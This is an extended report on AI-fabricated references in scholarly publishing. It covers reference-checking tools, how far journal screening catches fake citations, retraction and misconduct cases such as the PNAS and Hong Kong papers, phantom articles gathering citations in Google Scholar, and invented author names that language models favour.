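| Hallucinator | At least nine, including PubMed and Europe PMC | 4 | 16 |
| HalRef | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP, OpenAlex | 9 | 30 |
| RefChecker | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP, ACL Anthology | 1 | 20 |

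Searching more databases did not reliably help. HalRef searches DBLP as well as every database that CheckIfExist uses, yet it raised far more false alarms. HalRef looks for agreement between databases, so it may flag a real work that two of them describe differently. It may also have misread the reference lists, since it is designed for one paper layout.

No publisher could use a tool that raised 11 to 30 false alarms per paper. However, the test covered only three documents, all with problem references, and counted mild warnings about a mismatched field as flags. A publisher would get far fewer alarms by ignoring these warnings and checking only works that no database lists.

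CiteAudit, a free web application, has much better reported results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it is 97.2% accurate and checks about ten references in two seconds. At that speed, one copy of the program could process ICLR's 700,000 references in about 39 hours, so human review of the flagged references would be the bottleneck.

Even with 97.2% accuracy, CiteAudit could wrongly flag many sound papers in a screening programme. If it flagged 2.8% of genuine references, 68% of sound papers with 40 references would have at least one flag. The real share could be higher or lower, because the accuracy figure combines two kinds of mistake, flagging genuine references and missing fabricated ones, and depends on how many fabricated references the testers included.

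An editor shouldn't just paste a reference list into a chatbot. In the same tests, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, detected many of the fakes but also flagged nearly half of the legitimate references as hallucinated. A newer model with a good search tool may do better, but an editor would need test results for that model before relying on it.

Kleinert said that existing tools cannot reliably identify very realistic AI-generated references. Realism alone should not help a fake reference pass a database search, because an invented title will not be in Crossref, however convincing it is. A fake is more likely to pass if it uses a real title or a working DOI and the program checks only that field. Realism can also mislead an editor who then has to decide whether a missing article is invented or just badly indexed.

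A tool that raises false alarms can still be useful to authors. *CheckIfExist* (2026), a preprint by Abbonato, describes a free, open-source program that accepts a single reference or a whole document. The program compares the title, authors, journal, year and DOI with database records and labels each entry as verified, partly matched, mismatched or suspicious. Authors should already have most of the works they cite, so they can settle a false alarm in seconds, while an editor may need ten minutes. In Badalova and Mayr's test, the program missed only two of the 33 problem references, which matters more to an author than a few unnecessary warnings.

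Cabanac's tool, bibCheck, checks whether a cited work exists and whether a journal has retracted it. Scientists at CNRS, which helped to develop it, can use it for free. There seems to be no published test of its accuracy.

### How much gets through

Joe Shockman of Grounded AI reported a tenfold gap in problem references between submissions screened in pilot programmes and published work, which suggests that publishers catch a large proportion of them before publication. But Zhao and colleagues found that most non-existent references get through both preprint moderation and journal review.

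To check how well journals screen references, researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central. They estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references in the preprints remained in the published versions. Some of the rest may have disappeared because the author cut a paragraph.

The 85.3% figure covers only papers that a journal eventually published, because a preprint that every journal rejected has no published version to compare. It therefore shows how rarely reviewers and editors remove a fabricated reference from a paper they publish, but not how many manuscripts with fabricated references they reject.

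An invented example shows how both findings can be true. A journal receives 1,000 manuscripts containing 200 fabricated references. It rejects 700 manuscripts, which contain 193 of them, and accepts 300, which contain seven. Editing removes one of the seven, so 86% of the fabricated references in accepted manuscripts are published. The rate still falls from 20 per 100 submitted manuscripts to two per 100 published papers, which is Shockman's tenfold difference.

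In this example, the rejected manuscripts average about 12 times as many fabricated references as the accepted ones. The real difference may be smaller. On arXiv, where moderators screen preprints, Zhao and colleagues found that the hallucination rate in rejected manuscripts was 4.5 times that in accepted ones. If the same ratio held at a journal that accepts 30% of its submissions, rejection and editing together would reduce the rate about fourfold.

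The rest of Shockman's tenfold difference could easily have other causes. He counted potentially problematic references, including genuine works cited with the wrong DOI or journal, errors that copy editors often correct before publication. The pilot manuscripts may also have been newer than the published papers, and fabricated references were becoming more common. Grounded AI has not published the data, so nobody outside the company can separate these effects.

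Both claims can be true, but Shockman's ratio is weak evidence that publishers recognise fabricated references. Journals reject many manuscripts for poor methods or dull results, and some of these also contain fabricated references. A rejected author can also send the same manuscript to another journal. If that journal accepts it, the fabricated references are published, although the first publisher's figures would count them as stopped.

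At arXiv, moderators use automated tools to help decide whether a manuscript is suitable for the site, but this process isn't designed to audit references. Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated. The moderators probably rejected the manuscripts for other faults.

Even so, an estimated 78.8% of fake references passed moderation. The simplest explanation is that moderators accept most manuscripts. If rejected manuscripts contained 6% of all submitted references, and fakes were 4.5 times as common in them as in accepted manuscripts, moderation would stop about 22% of the fakes, close to the 21.2% that Zhao and colleagues estimate. To stop many more, moderators would have to check references directly or reject a much larger share of submissions.

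Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, before ICLR screened its 2026 submissions and before arXiv announced stricter rules on hallucinated references. Johnston said she began checking for such references only in 2025. The 85.3% and 78.8% figures therefore mostly reflect journals and moderators that relied on somebody noticing these references by chance, and a lower proportion may get past the newer checks.

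## Correction, retraction and misconduct

A journal can respond to problems in a published paper with three kinds of notice. A correction changes particular details and leaves the rest of the paper unchanged, as when the *International Dental Journal* replaced its false reference to Cabanac's work. An expression of concern warns readers of a possible problem while the journal investigates. A retraction declares the whole paper unreliable, although the text usually stays online with the notice attached.

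Many journals follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body for editors and publishers. In its retraction guidelines, COPE advises editors to retract an article when they have clear evidence that the findings are unreliable, and to correct it when only a small part of an otherwise reliable article is wrong. It advises an expression of concern when the evidence is inconclusive or the investigation is long. The guidelines describe the purpose of retraction as correcting the literature rather than punishing authors. COPE holds authors responsible for everything in a manuscript, including any part that an AI tool produced.

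Fabricated references fit this scheme badly. There is often no doubt that the reference is false, yet the findings may be sound without it.

Some journals also use retraction with replacement, in which the authors correct the article and the journal publishes the new version in place of the retracted one. According to the encyclopaedia article *Retraction in academic publishing*, this practice developed to fix errors without implying that the authors were dishonest.

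### Four cases

On 6 July 2026, PNAS (the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*) retracted a commentary on immune tissue around the ageing brain, nine months after publishing it. 李想俣 and 梅宝 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the commentary's authors had asked the AI assistant Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed numbers into formatted references and had not checked the output. Most of the dozen or more references match nothing in public databases. The commentary also contained an AI-generated figure, which PNAS forbids unless the software is the subject of the research.

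A PubMed number contains no clue to its article's title or authors, so a language model that does not look the number up has to guess them. Ordinary reference software fetches the record and rarely gets it wrong. If the authors' account is right, each false entry corresponded to a real article whose number they already had, and they could have produced a correct list quickly. PNAS still retracted the commentary, but the banned figure gave it a second reason, so the case does not show what the journal would have done about the references alone.

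On 17 October 2025, *China Population and Development Studies*, a Springer Nature journal, published a paper on fertility in Hong Kong. At least 20 of its 61 references seemed not to exist, according to *Top-11 global university professor resigns after AI-generated fake citations found* (Ngo, 2025). The corresponding author, Paul Yip of the University of Hong Kong, said that the first author, a doctoral student, had used AI to help with the references and had failed to verify them. Yip said he learned of the problem only when allegations spread online.

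The journal first defended the work, according to The Star's headline *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025). The Standard's *HKU PhD student's paper under investigation over suspected AI-generated references* describes an editor's note of 14 November in which the journal then announced an investigation under COPE's guidelines. The journal retracted the paper on 15 December, after Yip asked it to. Springer Nature acknowledged in the retraction note that the editorial office had overlooked verifying the references.

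In the third case, the author used AI at an earlier stage. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article in September 2025 on how biased algorithms can worsen health care inequities, and retracted it on 28 May 2026. The retraction notice (reproduced in Information for Practice's *Retraction*, 2026) states that the author used generative AI "to identify and understand referenced sources" without declaring it or adequately checking the references. The journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review. Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026) adds that the sole author was still in high school and agreed to the retraction. The journal's publisher, BMJ Group, declined to explain the manipulation.

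An author who relies on AI to find and understand sources may never have read them, so there may be no real works to restore in place of the fabricated references. For the PNAS paper, a list of the real works apparently existed.

The *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article, in which 12 of 14 references did not exist, is the hardest to classify as error or misconduct. Its sole author, the psychologist Marie Atallah, told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the wrong draft. She said that false references had entered the text while she was revising it with AI tools, and that she had "either deleted or kept in to verify later" the ones she noticed. She also said that a brain injury affects her planning and attention to detail.

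Atallah then sent Retraction Watch a new list of 21 references, but its reporters could verify only four. The 25 references in a third list all appeared to be real. She said the article's content and claims had not changed. Springer Nature was investigating in March 2026 and does not seem to have announced a decision since.

An editor who receives a list like the third one has to work out where it came from. Atallah said she had spent five years on the paper and had used published literature to support each claim. If so, the new list restores the sources she worked from. But an author could also produce a similar list by searching for works that agree with sentences already written. Notes or dated files from the original research could help an editor tell the difference.

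### When should a journal retract?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, want journals to retract any paper found to contain a fabricated reference. In a commentary published alongside the Lancet audit and quoted by Retraction Watch, they argue that people who agree to be authors take responsibility for the entire paper, and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully.

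Their rule is easy to apply and saves editors from arguing about how much a reference mattered. But they hope it will change other authors' behaviour, and deterrence is not the purpose of retraction under COPE's guidelines. The rule also depends heavily on how "fabricated" is defined. An editor who called the dental paper's reference fabricated, when it was a real preprint credited to the wrong journal, would have to retract a paper whose results did not depend on that reference. And if *Nature*'s projection is right, journals and book publishers would have to retract more than 110,000 publications from 2025.

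Topaz would retract a paper only when the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and he gave the example of the urology paper in which 18 of 30 checked references were false. He considers a correction more proportionate for one or two incidental references. About 91% of the 2,810 affected papers in his audit had only one or two fabricated references, so he and the two editors could disagree about as many as 2,560 papers. The true number is probably lower, because even a single false reference can be central if it supplies the key measurement.

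David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, also thinks retraction should depend on the reference's role in the paper. His co-author Mohammad Hosseini told Naddaf and Quill that a journal must publish a correction even if the findings are unaffected and the authors disclosed their use of AI. Sakai and colleagues are more lenient, preferring voluntary corrections to penalties.

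Cabanac is more concerned with speed. He compares a paper with hallucinated references to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts" and wants publishers to issue an expression of concern promptly, then decide whether to correct or retract.

The table applies three of these views to the four cases. The entries for Topaz and for Sakai and colleagues are inferences from their general arguments.

| Case | Bauchner and Rivara | Topaz | Sakai and colleagues | Outcome |
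|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNAS commentary | Retract | Probably retract, since most references were false | Correct the references | Retracted after nine months |
| Hong Kong fertility paper | Retract | Unclear, since the main results come from census data | Correct the references | Retracted after two months |
| *Journal of Medical Ethics* article | Retract | Depends on which claims the false references supported | Correct the references, but treat the review manipulation separately | Retracted after about eight months |
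| *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article | Retract | Probably retract, since 12 of 14 references were false | Correct the references | No decision announced |

The Hong Kong paper shows the difference between these views most clearly. Bai (2025) used census data from 1981 to 2021 to calculate how much of the fall in fertility came from changes in marriage and how much from changes in births within and outside marriage. Anyone with the same data could repeat that calculation without reading the cited works. The paper also interpreted the results through two social theories and drew lessons for policy, and those parts need real sources. Retraction with replacement would have suited it, because the census results could have stayed available while the authors rewrote the rest.

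Bauchner and Rivara could reply that a team which let 20 false references through may have been just as careless with the census tables. That suspicion is reasonable, but an editor can check it by asking for the data and code.

Sakai and colleagues' argument is weaker outside the field they studied. They were defending conference papers that reviewers accepted for a technical contribution, such as a new method. A commentary or an ethics article has no experiment, and its contribution is an argument that draws on other people's work.

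An early warning like the one Cabanac proposes would have helped in all four cases. The Hong Kong paper had something close to it, an editor's note that appeared four weeks after publication and a month before the retraction. Retraction Watch's March report mentions no such note on the *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article, although the publisher had known of the concerns since earlier in the year. A warning would do little harm in a case like this, where a librarian has already shown that most of the references are false.

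The three decided cases all ended in retraction, but this is weak evidence that journals have adopted Bauchner and Rivara's rule. Each paper had several false references, two of the three had another fault as well, and in the third the corresponding author asked for the retraction. None of them shows what a journal does about a single false reference in an otherwise sound study. The dental paper was such a case, and its journal corrected it rather than retracting it.

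Some publishers give more weight to whether the authors can explain the errors. Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that the publisher corrects a paper when the authors can document how the errors arose and show that the rest is reliable. More often, Graf said, the errors reflect broader problems with the content. Taylor & Francis seems to have applied a similar test to an editorial on academic freedom by three editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. At least nine of its 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. Retraction Watch reports that the publisher asked the editors for details, found that their answers did not resolve the concerns, and retracted the editorial about six months after publishing it.

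This test is sensible for borderline papers because the explanation affects how far to trust the rest of the work. But it favours authors who keep good records, and perhaps those who are good at making up convincing explanations.

### Mistake, negligence or fabrication

Unlike a retraction, which is a judgement about a paper, a finding of misconduct is a judgement about a person and usually depends on what that person knew or intended. US federal rules, for example, define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and they exclude honest error.

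Bauchner and Rivara wrote that a fabricated reference in a published paper is "consistent with research misconduct" and that journals and institutions should treat it that way, according to MedPage Today (2026). Topaz thinks many of the fabricated references his team found are honest mistakes by authors who did not check an AI tool's output. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that PLOS does not automatically call fabricated references misconduct, because the definition of misconduct includes intent.

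Much of the disagreement concerns recklessness, which means knowingly ignoring a risk. An author who pastes in a chatbot's references without knowing that chatbots invent them has made an honest mistake. An author who knows this and still does not check the references may be reckless, and one who knowingly cites a work that does not exist has fabricated a source. The printed reference is identical in all three cases. As the problem has become better known, ignorance has become a weaker defence, at least for experienced researchers.

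The PNAS authors perhaps have the best claim to honest error, because they gave the software what looked like a clerical task and already had the article numbers. Atallah told Retraction Watch that AI "carries the known risk of hallucinated references", so she can't claim she was unaware of the risk. She says in her defence that she uploaded the wrong file. That would make the submission an accident, although she also says she deliberately kept doubtful references in her drafts.

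Resnik and Hosseini proposed a narrower test in March 2026. They would class references to non-existent works as misconduct in literature reviews and bibliometric studies (statistical studies of publications) if the references serve as data that directly support the findings. If a review reports that nine of twelve trials found a benefit, but three of the nine do not exist, a quarter of its evidence is invented, much as if a chemist had made up measurements. A non-existent reference cited for a general remark in the introduction would not meet the test.

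By this standard, the Hong Kong paper does not look like data fabrication, because its data came from the census. The PNAS commentary and the *Journal of Medical Ethics* article did not survey the literature in this sense, so they probably would not qualify either. The *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* article is the most likely to qualify, if its conclusions rest on the studies it cites. Even then, an institution would have to consider whether the author was reckless or merely confused.

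### How misconduct boards have ruled

Danish law defines fabrication as the undisclosed construction of data or its replacement with fictitious data. University Post's *When does an AI error become research misconduct?* describes two cases from 2025 in which Denmark's national misconduct board had to decide whether AI-generated references count as data under this definition. The board decided that the references were fabrication in both cases, but it found misconduct, which also requires intent or gross negligence, in only one.

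In February, the board cleared a group of researchers whose research application contained fictitious references. They had not written the affected sections and had followed their institution's guidelines for reviewing the application. In May, the board found Hans Bonde, a former professor at the University of Copenhagen, guilty of misconduct over a manuscript with ten fictitious passages and references in its introduction, including a work attributed to "John Doe". A journal editor had noticed the errors, and Bonde had withdrawn the manuscript before publication. The board took into account the number of fabrications and Bonde's experience.

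Bonde disputes the ruling and has asked the board to reopen the case. Rasmus Grønved Nielsen, a law professor who wrote an opinion at Bonde's request, argues that "data" generally covers primary sources and not literature cited as background. Thomas Riis, another law professor at Copenhagen, replies that the word should be read broadly, based on the documents prepared with the law. Resnik and Hosseini's test is closer to Nielsen's position and would give Bonde a stronger defence, at least for the references, because material in an introduction rarely serves as data.

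The Danish approach has an advantage over a blanket rule in either direction, because the board could call the references fabricated without deciding that everyone named on the document had behaved dishonestly. Danish law also requires the error to be material to the research, and universities can treat lesser cases as questionable practice.

Sweden's national board has also found misconduct in some cases and not in others. It found misconduct in a Lund University doctoral thesis with 14 fabricated references, according to Lundagård's *AI use suspected in Lund University doctoral thesis*. The researcher denied using AI, blamed stress and reference software, and argued that the in-text citations were correct and only the reference list was wrong. The researcher kept the doctorate because the thesis had already passed examination.

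Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (September 2026) reported that the Swedish board had dismissed a case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University. Dignum's book *The AI Paradox* allegedly contained hallucinated references. Dignum denied that any were fabricated and attributed the faults to "ordinary editing mistakes".

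### Who decides

A journal can retract a paper without accusing anyone of misconduct. Hoch thinks the author's institution should judge any such accusation. This division makes sense because a journal can only ask for drafts and answers, while a university can require its staff to provide them.

In the Hong Kong case, RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reports that the university investigated and confirmed that AI had generated non-existent references, which the student had not disclosed. Yip stepped down as associate dean and left his research committees, and the student faced disciplinary procedures. The university also promised stronger compulsory training in the use of AI. By Yip's account, the student had added the references without his knowledge, but his loss of these positions is fair under Bauchner and Rivara's principle that each author answers for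 the whole paper.

Other authors have no institution suited to investigating them. In the case of its retracted article, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* said it would inform the author's organisation, a school district in Massachusetts. In July 2026, the journal retracted a second, unrelated article with fake references. Leiter (2026), in *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references*, passes on an account from the academic Johann Go that the author had used a Yahoo email address and claimed to work for the French anti-doping agency, whose website apparently showed no trace of them. If the affiliation was false, the agency had no employee to investigate.

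*What do retraction notices reveal about institutional investigations* analysed 7,318 retraction notices published up to 2019 and found that 73.7% gave no information about any investigation. About 12% mentioned an investigation by a journal, and about 10% mentioned one by a research organisation. So when a journal retracts a paper for false references, readers usually can't tell whether anyone has judged the author dishonest or cleared them.

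### Bans

Leiter proposes that journals agree to a five-year blacklist for anyone caught submitting fraudulent AI-generated references, because he thinks only a "draconian deterrent" will work. The preprint server arXiv has tightened its sanctions for unchecked LLM output, including hallucinated references, and threatens offending authors with a one-year ban, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*.

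A one-year ban from arXiv would be a serious setback in machine learning or physics, where researchers post preprints to share results quickly and to establish who had them first. Because the offence is a failure to check, arXiv may not have to prove that anyone meant to deceive, which is the hardest part of a misconduct case. But this also makes it easier to punish a co-author who trusted a colleague.

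A ban deters people only if they expect to be caught. Zhao and colleagues estimate that nearly four in five fake references passed arXiv's moderation before the stricter rules. A ban also depends on knowing who the author is. It would hurt a professor with a public career far more than someone who can submit the next paper under another name from a new email address.

### Papers without a notice

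When the Columbia team completed its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 papers found to contain fabricated references. The other 45 or so had received a correction, a retraction or some other response.

Many journals probably did not know about these references, because the team found them with its own software. Some of the papers were also only weeks old, while PNAS took nine months to retract its commentary. The 98.4% therefore mainly reflects how rarely anyone had noticed the problem, rather than publishers refusing to act. A count a year or two after the audit would better show how publishers respond once they know.

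Nobody seems to have published such a count. According to CIDRAP, Topaz and colleagues want research-integrity databases to give fabricated references their own category, which would make counting much easier. They also want publishers to screen papers already published, and article indexes to attach lasting warnings to the false references.

Volunteers are already adding to publishers' workload. Michał Wójcik, who recently completed a doctorate in neuroscience in Berlin, told Naddaf and Quill that he had found more than 500 papers with broken or mismatched DOIs, checked them by hand and reported them on PubPeer. Many of those references may be to real works but have the wrong DOI, so an editor would still have to check each one.

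The 65 publications that *Nature* flagged should be an easier test, because the five publishers have known about them since April 2026. None of the publishers seems to have announced what it found, and outsiders can't check how many of the publications now carry a notice because there is no public list of them.

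## How a non-existent article gathers citations

If a false reference stays in print, other authors can copy it. When several papers cite the same non-existent work, it becomes a phantom publication, and a reader who looks it up may find apparent proof that it is real. "Education Governance and Datafication" is a well-documented recent example.

### An article that neither author wrote

In December 2025, Ben Williamson, an education researcher at the University of Edinburgh, noticed that a manuscript sent to an academic journal he edits cited an article under his name that he had never written. He searched for the title online and found a second version of the reference, with a co-author and a different journal (Williamson, 2026, *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*).

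| Field | Version in the manuscript | Version found online |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | B. Williamson | B. Williamson and N. Piattoeva |
| Year | 2021 | 2022 |
| Journal | *European Educational Research Journal* | *Education and Information Technologies* |
| Volume and pages | 20(3), 279–296 | 27, 3515–3531 |

Both versions are plausible. Williamson writes about all three subjects in the title and has published in the first journal. He has also written with Nelli Piattoeva, though not for the second journal. Both volume numbers fit their years.

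Williamson then searched Google Scholar, which also had a record of the article. According to the librarian Aaron Tay, this record had 43 citations when a post about it appeared on the social network Bluesky.

Spennemann later used Google Scholar and ordinary Google searches to study citations of the phantom article in 137 papers he could open. The versions of the citation combine real authors, journals, dates and keywords, according to the summary of his study in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* He found duplicates in nearly 30% of cases.

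If everyone had copied the reference from a single record, most papers would have printed the same details, apart from a few typing errors. The variety suggests that many versions came from separate requests to a chatbot.

This account doesn't easily explain the oldest citations, which Tay found in papers dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT became public. He suggests that some of the errors may be human, such as merging two similar papers into one. Williamson and Piattoeva did publish related work together in 2019 and 2020. But both versions in the table are dated later than 2019, so a paper from that year must have cited a version with an earlier date, or its own date is false. Tay notes that the citing papers come from very poor sources, so their dates may be wrong.

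Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science told *Nature* that human and machine errors can often overlap. The citations to this non-existent article may be an example, with a person making the first mistake and chatbots making most of the later ones.

### How Google Scholar creates the record

A citation index collects papers, extracts their reference lists, matches each reference to a work it already holds and counts the matches. Indexes handle unmatched references differently. Google Scholar can create a record for the missing work from the reference alone.

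This citation-only entry has no abstract and usually no link to a document. But it appears in search results among real articles, with a title, authors and a citation count. The only warning is the word "CITATION" before the title, which many users may not notice or understand.

Citation-only entries have a legitimate purpose, because many real works exist only in print or on websites that Google Scholar doesn't cover. Tay's own blog posts have such entries because scholarly papers have cited them. The program can't distinguish an old book from an invented article when it has only a line in a reference list.

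A phantom can therefore gain citations in a cycle:

1. An author publishes a paper with a fabricated reference.
2. Google Scholar finds no matching document and creates a citation-only entry. Tay suspects that this happens only after several papers have cited the work.
3. Another author finds the entry, assumes that the article exists and cites it.
4. Google Scholar adds this citation to the count, so the article looks better established to the next author.

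Nobody knows how many of the 43 citations arose this way. Tay lists three other likely sources: people who copied the reference from another paper, language models that found it on a web page, and language models that invented a similar reference, which Google Scholar then grouped with the others. The count may therefore combine several versions of the reference.

Researchers have long copied references without reading the works. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20% of authors read the original papers they cite. They based the estimate on how often the same misprint recurred in different reference lists, since two authors are unlikely to make an identical typing error independently. That reasoning is less reliable now, because two authors who ask the same chatbot can print the same wrong details without copying from each other.

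The Williamson case is not unique. Sakai and colleagues found a false ACL 2024 entry that papers elsewhere had also cited. Zhao and colleagues report that entries existing only as citations are becoming more common, and their program would have accepted a non-existent article with 43 citations.

A phantom can also appear in library systems. Some journal and e-book platforms add a library link to every reference. When a reader clicks the link beside a phantom, the library's software creates a page from the details in the reference. The page looks like an ordinary catalogue record, and the reader can ask the library to obtain a copy.

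### Unmatched references in other indexes

Other indexes handle these references more cautiously.

| Index | What happens to an unmatched reference | Does the cited work get an entry in the main search? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | It can become a citation-only entry | Yes |
| Crossref | It stays in the citing paper's record, as the publisher deposited it | No |
| OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar | They appear to show only references that match a work they hold | No |
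| Scopus | It remains searchable as a "secondary document" | No, only in a separate list |
| Web of Science | It remains searchable through "Cited Reference Search" | No, only in a separate search |

Many AI search tools rely on OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar and follow citations from one paper to the next. The two indexes' approach is safer for these tools, which can't recommend a non-existent article that has no record. But the approach also hides real works outside the index, mostly books, reports and small journals.

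If the program accepts loose matches, it may make the opposite error and link a fabricated reference to a real paper with a similar title. The citation then counts toward the real paper, and the non-existent one gets no record of its own.

Scopus and Web of Science keep references that they can't match to a record in their databases, but only users who search for these references will see them. Researchers can use them to count the citations to a non-existent article, as Anne-Wil Harzing did in 2017 for one that had nothing to do with AI.

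### The article in Elsevier's author guide

Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor at Leiden University, noticed a sample reference in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal. The reference was to "The art of writing a scientific article", credited to J. van der Geer and two co-authors. Kroonenberg had once worked with someone named Van de Geer, so he tried to find the article.

The reference placed the article in volume 163 of the *Journal of Science Communications* in 2000, but the only journal with a similar name started in 2002. The article was an invented example that Elsevier's guidelines used to show authors how to format a reference.

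*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) reports that, in October 2017, 398 records in Web of Science cited this article. Nearly 90% of them were conference papers, and almost two-thirds of those had appeared in Procedia. Elsevier publishes this series, but the conference organisers select the papers.

Harzing examined the 20 most-cited papers on the list and could open 12. The non-existent article came first in the reference list in six of them and last in three. This suggested that authors had left it there by accident, and a conference website showed how that could have happened. The organisers had provided a complete dummy paper as a template, which ended with Elsevier's sample reference. Authors were supposed to replace all the text, but some apparently forgot to remove the sample reference, perhaps after using it as a model for their own.

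This explains the three papers that listed the phantom but never mentioned it in the text, though it does not fully explain another eight, which seemed to cite it for unrelated claims. Harzing suspects a combination of numbered references and a fault in the typesetting or proofing software. For example, suppose an author marked a claim about blood pressure "1" for the first source in the list. If the leftover sample then became number 1, the claim would point to an article on scientific writing.

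Fewer than 0.5% of the nearly 85,000 papers Procedia had published since 2009 cited the non-existent article. About 40 of the citing papers were in well-established journals, most of them Elsevier's, where copy editors should have caught the mistake.

A non-existent article can therefore collect hundreds of citations even if no one citing it believes it exists. The phantom in this case spread from a single source, and its authors, title and journal stayed largely the same, although Harzing searched for these details and would have missed heavily altered versions. The wrong title that Xu and colleagues linked to a website's "cite" button was just as uniform. "Education Governance and Datafication" appears in much more varied versions.

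### Invented scholars with working DOIs

Language models also invent authors for documents that do exist. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) used sets of 30 prompts to ask models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to make up experts. The same names recurred. Claude Sonnet 4 named its expert Elena Vasquez about two-thirds of the time. When asked for two people, it included both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 23% of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne in 93% of its answers. OpenAI's models favoured Elara Voss but did not regularly pair that name with another.

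The researchers then searched ResearchGate for these names and found 436 publication records. One profile listed 35 papers on subjects from oil refining to medical imaging and had no citations. Pages with the surnames the models produced most often became much more common from December 2025, reaching 62 in April 2026. Pages with comparable surnames that the models produced less often stayed between 2 and 11 a month.

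Their largest find was on Zenodo, a repository that CERN operates. Maiberg (2026) points out in *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* that anyone with a free account can obtain a DOI there. Brzozowski and Chung searched Zenodo for *Journal of Functional Materials* and *Journal of Computer Engineering*, two journal titles that had appeared alongside the invented names, rather than searching by author. Neither title is in Crossref, but both have websites that publish papers with DOIs that don't work.

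The search returned 1,661 records. Six were real papers from a journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 were dated 2020 to 2023, but 99% had received their DOIs in March or April 2026. Uploaders can choose the publication date on Zenodo, but the DOI registry records the registration date automatically, so somebody must have entered false dates.

Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers. Her name was not part of the search, so its frequency is good evidence that a language model helped produce some of the records. But 77 papers are less than 5% of the total, and none of the other most frequent authors had a name that models regularly invented in the researchers' tests. The false dates and journals are stronger evidence against the collection as a whole. Brzozowski and Chung also acknowledge that some of the names may belong to real researchers.

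In May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records, and Brzozowski and Chung write that the records did not yet appear in the citation lists of real papers. The records could therefore still contaminate indexes, but this has not yet been observed. Semantic Scholar did list two other papers by the invented author "Elara Voss".

If someone cites one of the Zenodo records, most reference checks will accept the citation because the DOI works and leads to a document with the stated title and authors. Only a reader who looks up the journal or the authors would discover the problem.

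These false dates also weaken the evidence that the Williamson phantom is older than ChatGPT. If some uploaders backdate papers by three years or more, the citing papers dated 2019 and 2021 could be backdated too.

### Can a model learn a phantom?

Developers train language models on large collections of text that include open-access research. The Pile, a public training dataset from 2020, contains papers from arXiv and PubMed Central, and Zhao and colleagues have since found rising numbers of untraceable references in both. New models trained on recent papers from these repositories will encounter fabricated references. The models could learn these references and suggest them to authors, who would publish them again. Brzozowski told Maiberg that text containing the invented names is already feeding back into models trained on the internet.

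Fabricated references in papers that developers can use are well documented. The rest of the loop is an inference, since there seems to be no published test showing that a model reproduced a phantom reference because it had learned it from a paper.

Some warnings have also overstated how much contaminated material there is. *The 17% Gap* (2026) warned that AI research risked "permanent reference rot", but a reanalysis has since overturned its 17% figure.

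Tay doubts that models learn individual phantoms, because these references make up a tiny fraction of the training text. But a model predicts each word from the words before it, so how often a phantom follows its supposed authors' names may matter more than its share of the whole text. Williamson and Piattoeva have written only a few works together, so a phantom with dozens of citations could be one of the references that most often follow their names.

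Even so, models seem to need far more repetition before they reproduce a reference accurately. In a test of 100 computer science references, GPT-4.1 gave almost word-for-word details only for papers with more than about 1,000 citations. Rao and colleagues describe another experiment, in which models suggested references for passages from 166 machine-learning papers. The real works among the suggestions had a median citation count 1,326 higher than the works originally cited. A non-existent article with 43 citations, spread over several versions, is well below the level of about 1,000 found in the GPT-4.1 test.

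The invented names allow a rough check of the feedback idea, because newer models should use them more often if models are learning them from AI-generated text. In tests by Brzozowski and Chung, however, the name Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, but in only 6% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's and 10% of Claude Opus 4.7's. The researchers think Anthropic deliberately suppressed the name, which could hide any feedback. But they infer this from the decline itself, and each percentage is based on only 30 prompts.

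Tay proposes a more direct test of whether models produce known historical phantoms unusually often. Elsevier's sample reference would be a good candidate because it has appeared for years in author guidelines, templates and hundreds of papers. If models can learn phantoms at all, they should have learned this one. If they fail to reproduce it, that would be strong evidence that the much rarer Williamson phantom did not come from memory.

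### Memory, guesswork or search

A language model could repeat the same fabricated reference for three different reasons, and each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised the reference | Exact details even without web search, but only in models trained after the phantom spread | No test that rules out the other two |
| Similar models make similar guesses | The same names and keywords, with varying journals, years and pages | The varied versions in Spennemann's papers |
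| A web search returns pages that cite the phantom | Exact details, but only when the model can search | Tay's test of ChatGPT |

Guesswork by language models can explain much of the repetition. The title contains little more than three common terms from Williamson's field, so a model asked for his work on the subject could easily produce it more than once. *What has ChatGPT read?* (2023) found the same kind of recombination in archaeology, where ChatGPT's fake references mostly joined the names of real researchers to fragments of real titles. ChatGPT was then less than a year old, so models had had little time to learn from its fake references.

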